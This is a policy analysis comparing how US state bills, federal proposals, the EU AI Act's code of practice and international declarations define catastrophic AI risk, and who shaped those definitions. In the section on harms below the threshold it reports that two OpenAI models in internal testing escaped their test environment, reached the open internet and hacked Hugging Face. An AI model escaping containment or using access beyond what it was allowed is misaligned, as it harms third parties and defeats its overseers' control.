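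On the day Trahan outlined her revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

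According to the announcement, the emergency power applies to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement gives no casualty threshold or list of causes. If the bill used those words as its legal test, the government could act against a model that endangered ten people, which it could not do with the FRONTIER Act's stop orders. But the phrase comes from a quote by Jacobs, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

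Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, and critics accused it of letting companies dictate acceptable body counts. That criticism confuses a limit on federal power with permission to cause harm, but it identifies a real problem. A threshold for emergency powers prevents officials from using those powers against smaller dangers, whereas a threshold that only triggers a safety report leaves such dangers unreported.

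In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require more than disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

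The senators had published no text by then, so it was unclear whether they would use the states' definition. The definition would matter more in their bill than in SB 53, which requires a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to describe it, because a duty of care would require the developer to design its model to prevent that risk. Cruz has said the talks concern catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covered only those, its duty of care would not extend to a model's help with a nerve agent. Whether states could still regulate that help would depend on whether the senators tied preemption to the definition, as the FRONTIER Act did in July, or overrode state AI laws more broadly.

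## The European Union and other countries

Nearly every American bill sets a numerical threshold for catastrophe, though the thresholds differ. The European Union (EU) regulates many of the same companies without one. Under the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are supposed to assess whether those models could help with CBRN weapons, however few people an attack might hurt. The main international declarations on frontier AI since 2024 set no casualty or damage threshold either, and none repeats the California wording.

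The EU's AI Act named CBRN risks in June 2024, fifteen months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, so the EU cannot have copied that law. The European and American texts are probably similar because their drafters used some of the same earlier sources, including a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, and heard from many of the same experts and companies.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act, which lawyers cite as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, entered into force on August 1, 2024, though many of its duties began later. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy of the act's original definitions, gives the term three parts:

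- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on the model.

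In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to make the act simpler to implement.

The first part of the EU definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, so its scope changes as the technology improves. Suppose a leading model can find the mistake in a failed nerve-agent synthesis. California's definition would treat that help the same way however old the model was. Under the EU definition, the developer could argue a few years later that the risk no longer counts because many ordinary models can do the same. The code of practice largely keeps such risks covered by telling companies to treat CBRN risks as systemic.

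The definition does not state how large the harm must be. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's preamble, comes closest to giving a size when it mentions a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", but this is the last of many examples, not a minimum. The same recital lists CBRN weapons and cyberattacks alongside discrimination and disinformation.

The act also covers more models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can designate smaller models too. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers do not publish how much computing they use.

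### The code's four named risks

The act describes developers' duties only in broad terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but the act binds developers whether or not they sign. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

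The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents".
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
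- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers".

The CBRN entry includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do. It applies to the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or related materials, while California's clause covers only creation or release.

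California's clause depends on how good the help is, while the code's depends mainly on how much difference the help makes to an attacker. If a poisoner used a model to write emails to a chemical supplier, the emails would probably fall short of California's standard, but they would count under the code if they made the chemicals much easier to get. If a model gave expert-level help to a chemist who could have managed almost as well alone, California's clause would apply, even though the help made little difference. A regulator could still argue that the code covers this help, because its glossary defines a list that follows "including" as a minimum, not a complete list.

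The code does not exclude public information, though its test of whether barriers are lowered has some of the same effect. Repeating a recipe from a library book lowers no significant barrier, but organizing scattered documents into a working method may lower one a great deal, even if every fact was already public.

The code also has its own rule for help that other models already give. A developer may do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that anyone can download. The weapons clause of the July FRONTIER Act does not rule out that argument.

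The table applies the two definitions to some particular cases.

| Case | California wording | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a nerve agent that could hurt ten people | Not covered | Covered |
| Help for a gang that directs a ransomware attack on hospitals | Not covered | Covered if the attack is large-scale and sophisticated |
| A lab accident with a dangerous pathogen, caused by a model's bad advice | Not covered | Covered |
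| A model that nobody can shut down, with no foreseeable mass casualties | Not covered | Covered |
| Help for a campaign to deceive millions of voters | Not covered | Covered |
| An unsupervised model that could steal $2 billion in one incident | Covered | Not a named risk, but possibly a loss of control |
| Bad medical advice that could kill 60 people | Not covered | Not a named risk, but possibly one the developer must identify |

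The theft is the only case in the table where California's definition is clearer than the code. California's list of causes includes theft, while the code lists "lawlessness" only as a tendency that may give rise to a systemic risk.

The last row depends on the code's requirement that signatories look beyond the four named risks for others that threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples they must consider include major accidents, public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". This open list could cover a danger that nobody had thought of in 2025. It also gives companies less certainty than California's closed list, and two careful developers could reasonably identify different risks.

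### Limits that companies set themselves

Without a casualty threshold, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. The code gives that decision first to the developer:

1. The developer writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, justifies them and describes the safeguards that each tier would need.
2. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable by its own criteria.
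3. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It reports what it did to the AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models.

The number of possible victims still matters under the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but the Act sets no minimum number. A fairly likely attack with 40 victims could require stronger safeguards than a much less likely one with 60. Under the California wording, only the attack with 60 victims could count.

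Under SB 53, the state defines how large a disaster must be, and the developer decides how much to do about it. The European code instead lets the developer set its own risk tiers but commits it to reducing the risks to an acceptable level. This avoids the odd result that a 51st victim determines whether an event counts as a catastrophe. But a developer can choose lenient tiers, so much depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to challenge them.

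The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter were worried about this. In a statement published with the chapter, they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

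The public may learn less in Europe than in California. SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Signatories of the code give their frameworks and assessments to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials see material on a wider range of risks, but the public may have to rely on what companies publish under American law.

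### Serious incidents

For incident reports the EU does use fixed thresholds, and they are far lower than California's. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person. The safety chapter sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
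| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. If a poisoner used a chatbot's help to kill three people with a gas that could not have hurt more than a dozen, the developer would have to report the deaths under the code but not under SB 53, because the attack did not come from a catastrophic risk. The same goes for a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, if the developer thinks it reasonably likely that the chatbot contributed.

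Similarly, the code requires a report whenever model weights are stolen, while SB 53 requires one only if the theft leads to a death or injury.

Some European deadlines are longer, however. The code allows ten days to report a death, while Illinois allows 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents (CSIS wrongly gives 15 days).

CSIS concludes that the EU "goes the furthest" in defining catastrophic impacts, but it compares Europe's serious incidents with America's catastrophic risks. In the EU, a single death triggers a report but does not by itself make a risk systemic. The closer American counterpart to a serious incident is the "critical safety incident", which can also involve a single death. The EU's rules are still wider when these closer counterparts are compared, but the gap is smaller than one death against more than 50 casualties suggests.

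### Which text came first

The main European and American texts developed over the same two years.

| Date | European and international texts | American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, at the UK's AI Safety Summit | Biden's Executive Order 14110 |
| May and June 2024 | Seoul commitments and ministerial statement; AI Act | |
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
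| March 2025 | Third draft of the code | Early copy of SB 53 with "foreseeable and material risk" |
| July 2025 | Final code | Wiener proposes publication duties for SB 53 |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |

Some American wording probably reached Europe, but it came from the federal government. Biden's order was partly about models that could help people make CBRN weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". Recital 110 of the AI Act similarly refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", and the code uses a similar phrase. All three texts also mention the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The recital cites "international approaches" as the source of its list, so its drafters may have taken the idea from the discussions around the UK summit rather than directly from the order.

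President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. European law still uses the phrase about barriers to entry, while California, New York and Illinois define help with weapons by whether it is expert-level.

The code's list of risks was probably settled before SB 53 was finalized. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates from March 2025. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document by a group that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on that draft and lists the same four risks as the final code. It also draws on safety policies that AI companies had already published, which suggests the European list and the companies' lists were easy to combine.

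CSIS argues that the texts evolved together through people who worked on both sides of the Atlantic, rather than through the "Brussels effect", scholars' term for the EU exporting its rules through the size of its market. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and many civil society groups each lobbied on most of these texts.

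Bengio's and Bommasani's roles are good evidence that ideas could spread, but they do not show that any particular phrase did. Bengio's role is stronger evidence because his group worked on the safety rules, while Bommasani's worked on transparency, which is in a different chapter of the code.

CSIS's account also explains the similarities better than the differences. Shared experts and companies could well have produced a common list that starts with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they did not produce a common threshold. State legislators who copied California almost always kept its threshold, so Europe's drafters probably shared the Americans' worries without working from their text.

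Illinois's SB 3444 is the only state bill with a direct link to the European code, and the influence ran from Europe to America. The bill offered a liability shield based on New York's narrower definition of catastrophe, but would have accepted work on Europe's wider list of risks as one way to qualify.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, a month before the EU adopted the AI Act, 27 countries at a summit in Seoul signed a ministerial statement promising to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as a first and gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk.

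Companies made separate pledges in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, 16 companies signed at first, including OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a framework explaining the level at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If safeguards could not keep a risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the levels themselves, with advice from their home governments where appropriate.

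Later laws kept different parts of this arrangement. California and the states that followed it required companies to publish a framework but wrote their own definition of catastrophe. The EU's code let companies set the risk levels themselves, under a regulator's supervision. None of the three state laws includes the promise to stop if the risk stays too high.

CSIS cites a tracker by the watchdog Project Midas that graded how well companies had kept these promises. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. That record supports turning such promises into law, whichever definition of catastrophe the law uses.

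### The declarations of 2026

Two years after Seoul, national leaders were still asking for common standards. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21, 2026, carries the names of the president of the European Commission and leaders from Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and other countries. They call for mandatory testing before release and suggest an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement does not mention CBRN weapons or any number of casualties.

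A capability threshold is easier to test than a casualty threshold. Evaluators can observe a capability, for example by checking whether novices can complete part of a laboratory procedure with a model's help. They can only estimate whether a future attack would hurt more than 50 people, based on the attacker's likely skill, target and luck. A capability threshold avoids that estimate, although someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough.

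The Paris Call followed on November 9. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on loss of control. These are three of the four risks in the EU's code, which also includes manipulation. Unlike the California wording, the Call's reference to cyber misuse is not limited to attacks that a model carries out unsupervised.

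The declaration sets no common risk limits. In it, governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", but they do not specify how large. The passage on sharing warnings names "serious cyber and AI control incidents". A thwarted attempt to make a nerve agent would be covered only if it counted as one of the "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

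*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration was too weak. The complaint is fair on risk limits. For instance, developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, but the text does not state when they would have to use them.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to a list of urgent aims in the Canadian version. The passage on CBRN weapons is the same in the Canadian and Dutch texts. Neither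 list includes the United States, China, South Korea, Brazil, Google or Meta.

A government's own laws may differ from what it has publicly signed. CSIS's comparison does not cover national laws or bills in the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Brazil or China, so it doesn't show whether any of them has borrowed from California.

The companies that signed the Paris Call commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so their strongest promise depends on national definitions. In Europe, a developer keeping this promise would have to address a chemical weapon that could hurt ten people, but in the United States, where the existing standards come from the states, it could leave that weapon out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

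## Why legislators reused the definition, and the objections to it

In the United States, advocacy groups, governors, the largest developers and bill sponsors who worked together across state lines wanted state laws to match. There is fairly good public evidence about who wanted matching laws, but little about who wrote the definition.

### Sponsors and advocacy groups

CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, but does not explain how. In September 2026, after all three state laws had passed, their sponsors acted together publicly. In a letter, Wiener, Didech and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Edly-Allen and Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, also signed. The letter does not concern the text of their bills.

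The accompanying press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, describes the RAISE Act as building on SB 53, which is true only of the amended act. Didech is the clearest personal link between the early drafts and the later laws, since he sponsored HB 3506 in 2025 and then took SB 315 through the Illinois House.

In California, a bill's "sponsor" can also be an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three such sponsors for SB 53: Encode Justice (now Encode AI), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Staff of the Secure AI Project also supported bills in Michigan, Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee that used some version of the definition.

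An advocacy group could therefore have written the draft that several sponsors seem to have used in early 2025, but no public document confirms this. There is better evidence about who influenced later changes to SB 315. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans all contributed to amendments. Those amendments dealt with matters such as audits and deadlines and did not change the definition.

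### Governors

The best-documented copying happened in New York. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, a new oversight office and a duty to describe safety measures in detail. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test that would have used computing costs instead of revenue to decide which companies the law covered.

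City & State mentions no dispute over the definition of catastrophe. Legislators apparently copied California's definition along with the rest of the text, while the two sides argued about duties and coverage.

Hochul's stated reason was uniformity. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she describes the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 had also stressed aligning standards across jurisdictions, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

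OpenAI's influence on the governors is disputed. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the company's lobbyists were particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, said that the company weakened New York's law largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

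Lehane had reason to claim credit and Calvin to assign blame, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that OpenAI reported more than $300,000 in California lobbying expenses for the 2025–2026 legislative cycle, which confirms that OpenAI lobbied but not that its lobbying had an effect. In Politico's account, neither Lehane nor Calvin claims that OpenAI wrote the definition.

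### OpenAI's "reverse federalism" and Anthropic's proposal

OpenAI first sought a single federal rule. In March 2025 it urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). When Congress did not act, the company turned to the states. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism," in which large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard.

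Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the fight over data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because the laws prevented people from suing over violations. He said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists the elements that states should share: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He does not list a common definition of catastrophe, although laws with the same duties would still differ if they applied them to different risks. He also argues that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. This is in tension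 with a definition that begins with CBRN weapons, because California would need a highly technical review if its attorney general wanted to challenge a company's judgment that its model's help with a nerve agent was not "expert-level".

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May 2026. In an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, the company wrote that it had engaged with policymakers as the bill took shape. Edly-Allen had already filed a bill with California's definition in February, and OpenAI was still defending SB 3444 in April, so the endorsement cannot explain how the definition reached Illinois. It more likely helped SB 315 pass. Calvin was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement because he had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits.

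OpenAI still wants a federal law to replace the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's June blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was also asking for evaluations before release. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC that is trying to get state AI laws preempted. Politico reports that the super PAC's network spent well over $1 million against Bores's campaign for the US House.

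Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was still a bill. In July 2025 it also published a transparency framework for legislators to use at the state, federal or international level. According to CSIS, the framework covers only the largest developers and requires them to disclose their safety practices. It omits the security measures found in the eight other texts that CSIS compares. Anthropic meant the framework to inform the debate over state bills, and it resembles the publication duties that Wiener added to SB 53 that month. The framework cannot be the source of the definition, because SB 53 already contained an early version by March.

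The table separates documented influence from what remains a guess.

| Text | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2026 amendment | Hochul proposed SB 53's text almost verbatim | How much OpenAI's lobbying influenced her |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators modeled it on the California and New York laws; Anthropic and the Secure AI Project contributed to amendments | Who chose the definition for Edly-Allen's earlier bills |
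| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Its definition matches SB 53's word for word | Whether an outside group supplied the text |
| Illinois HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668 | Their definitions nearly match | Who wrote the draft behind them |
| Nebraska LB 1083 and Tennessee HB 1898 | The Secure AI Project supported both | Whether it drafted either |

### Harms below the threshold

A threshold of more than 50 casualties leaves out attacks that almost anyone would call disasters, such as a poisoning that kills 40 people. Supporters can reply that the threshold applies to the risk, not the actual toll. A model that can help someone make enough nerve agent to kill 40 people can usually help make enough to kill 60, so the developer has to assess the same ability either way.

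This reply works for risk assessments but not for incident reports, which depend partly on what happened. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, did not trigger California's disclosure rules.

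SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary, the July 2025 draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", so it might have covered the hack. Legislators later limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, one of their concessions to the bill's opponents. New York then copied the narrower rule.

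After the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. As OpenAI describes it, this duty would not depend on a casualty threshold. It would also make California's law differ from the other two unless legislators amended those to match. Five weeks earlier, Lehane had urged states to keep their laws aligned and warned against "policy creep".

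### Everyday harms

In 2024 eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, they complained that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. One of them, Scott Peters, later praised the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophe at least as narrowly as SB 1047 did.

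Wiener called the complaint "bad-faith whataboutism". The New Republic points out that California already had laws on deceptive AI in elections, nonconsensual deepfakes and employment discrimination. States have since considered far more bills on everyday harms than on catastrophes. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, close to 100 of them about chatbots, while MultiState finds a handful of bills on catastrophic risk each session. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate California law named for a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT.

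State legislators have therefore not had to choose between the two kinds of law. The objection is stronger against a federal law that regulates only catastrophic risks but preempts state laws on other subjects, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act would partly have done.

### Whether the narrow definition helped the laws pass

Supporters can also argue that a broader law would have failed. CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law, and that legislators had moved toward a narrower definition of catastrophe than SB 1047's. California's committee lists narrower definitions among the changes that addressed objections to SB 53, so the definition probably helped it pass.

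But CSIS's finding does not show that the definition was the main cause, because SB 1047 was already limited to mass casualties and other grave harms, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute much of the controversy to other provisions: liability for developers, a required shutdown capability, monitoring of cloud customers and a rigid computing threshold. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The members of Congress did criticise the bill's choice of harms, but for being too narrow.

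A better test is to compare bills that share a definition but impose different duties. Edly-Allen's SB 3261 and SB 315 used the same definition and went before the same legislature in the same session. Only SB 315 passed, and it lacked SB 3261's release ban and child-safety rules. New York dropped the release ban even as it broadened the definition in several respects. Both cases suggest that the duties mattered more than the definition.

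But modest duties were not enough to get a bill passed either, since the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills all failed. White House pressure probably helped defeat the Utah bill, and all three states that passed laws have Democratic governors and legislatures. There are too few bills, and too many differences among them, to tell how much the definition helped the successful ones pass.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

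Critics quoted in California's July 2025 committee analysis argued that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that early rules could stifle innovation. The committee responded by quoting the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, which warns that acting on limited evidence may produce unnecessary rules, but that waiting may leave society unprepared.

That passage describes a dilemma without resolving it. The better reply is that SB 53 requires relatively little and can produce evidence about the risk. The committee's September analysis compares the law's reports with what the tobacco industry failed to disclose about smoking and lung cancer. If the risk is small, honest assessments should help to show that.

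The September analysis also explains the choice of causes. Newsom's expert group had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. According to the committee, each listed cause used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide them through making a new one. This reasoning fits both the phrase "expert-level assistance" and the exclusion for public information.

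Supporters also cite the companies' own tests. Three leading developers have reported that their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Such tests usually measure help with parts of the work, not whether a novice could carry out an attack with more than 50 casualties. They are a good reason to require risk assessments, but they do not establish how likely such an attack is. Loss of control looks less speculative since the Hugging Face hack, though the hack fell far short of the casualty threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

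### Copied flaws

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition along with its gaps. For example, the definition omits cyberattacks that people direct and doesn't define the term "expert-level".

The shared computing threshold causes a similar problem. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though federal testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. More efficient training could also put more dangerous models below it. Lowering the threshold would have a drawback too. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a threshold that covers too many models burdens relatively harmless ones.

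Shared wording makes flaws easier to correct. If a court or an Illinois auditor works out what "expert-level" means, officials in the other states can use the same reading. Legislators can also copy an amendment as easily as they copied the original definition. But three legislatures would have to pass it, and people who value uniformity may resist a change by the first state. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to Illinois's audits partly because they broke with the idea of one framework for three states.

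CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told Schweikert that modest standards could become the long-term norm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that a company could comply with SB 53 while admitting that it did essentially nothing about these risks, and could drop a safety commitment by publishing a new policy.

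So far, states have been much more willing to change the duties than the definition. New York went further than SB 53 only in the duties it imposed, though Bores told City & State that the state had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Start-ups that build on large models

Engine argues that the shared template may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else, because rules for the biggest models also affect the start-ups that build on them. Kudon objected more specifically to SB 315, warning that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers and that small companies adapting large open-source models could meet the definition of a frontier developer.

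The audit objection rests on a misreading of the bill, which requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's legislators had added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, setting it at $100 million and later raising it to $500 million. Kudon replied that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

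His concern about open-source models is more reasonable, but California's wording largely addresses it. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model. A start-up that downloads a large model and adapts it for hospital billing would use only a tiny fraction of that. Even if the law did cover the start-up, its revenue would be too low for the framework and audit requirements to apply. It would have only lighter duties, such as publishing a short transparency report and reporting incidents.

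The laws could still affect start-ups indirectly if a large developer raised its prices to cover compliance costs, restricted what customers can do with a model or decided not to release one openly. Engine gives no example of this, and many large developers were publishing safety frameworks before the laws required them.
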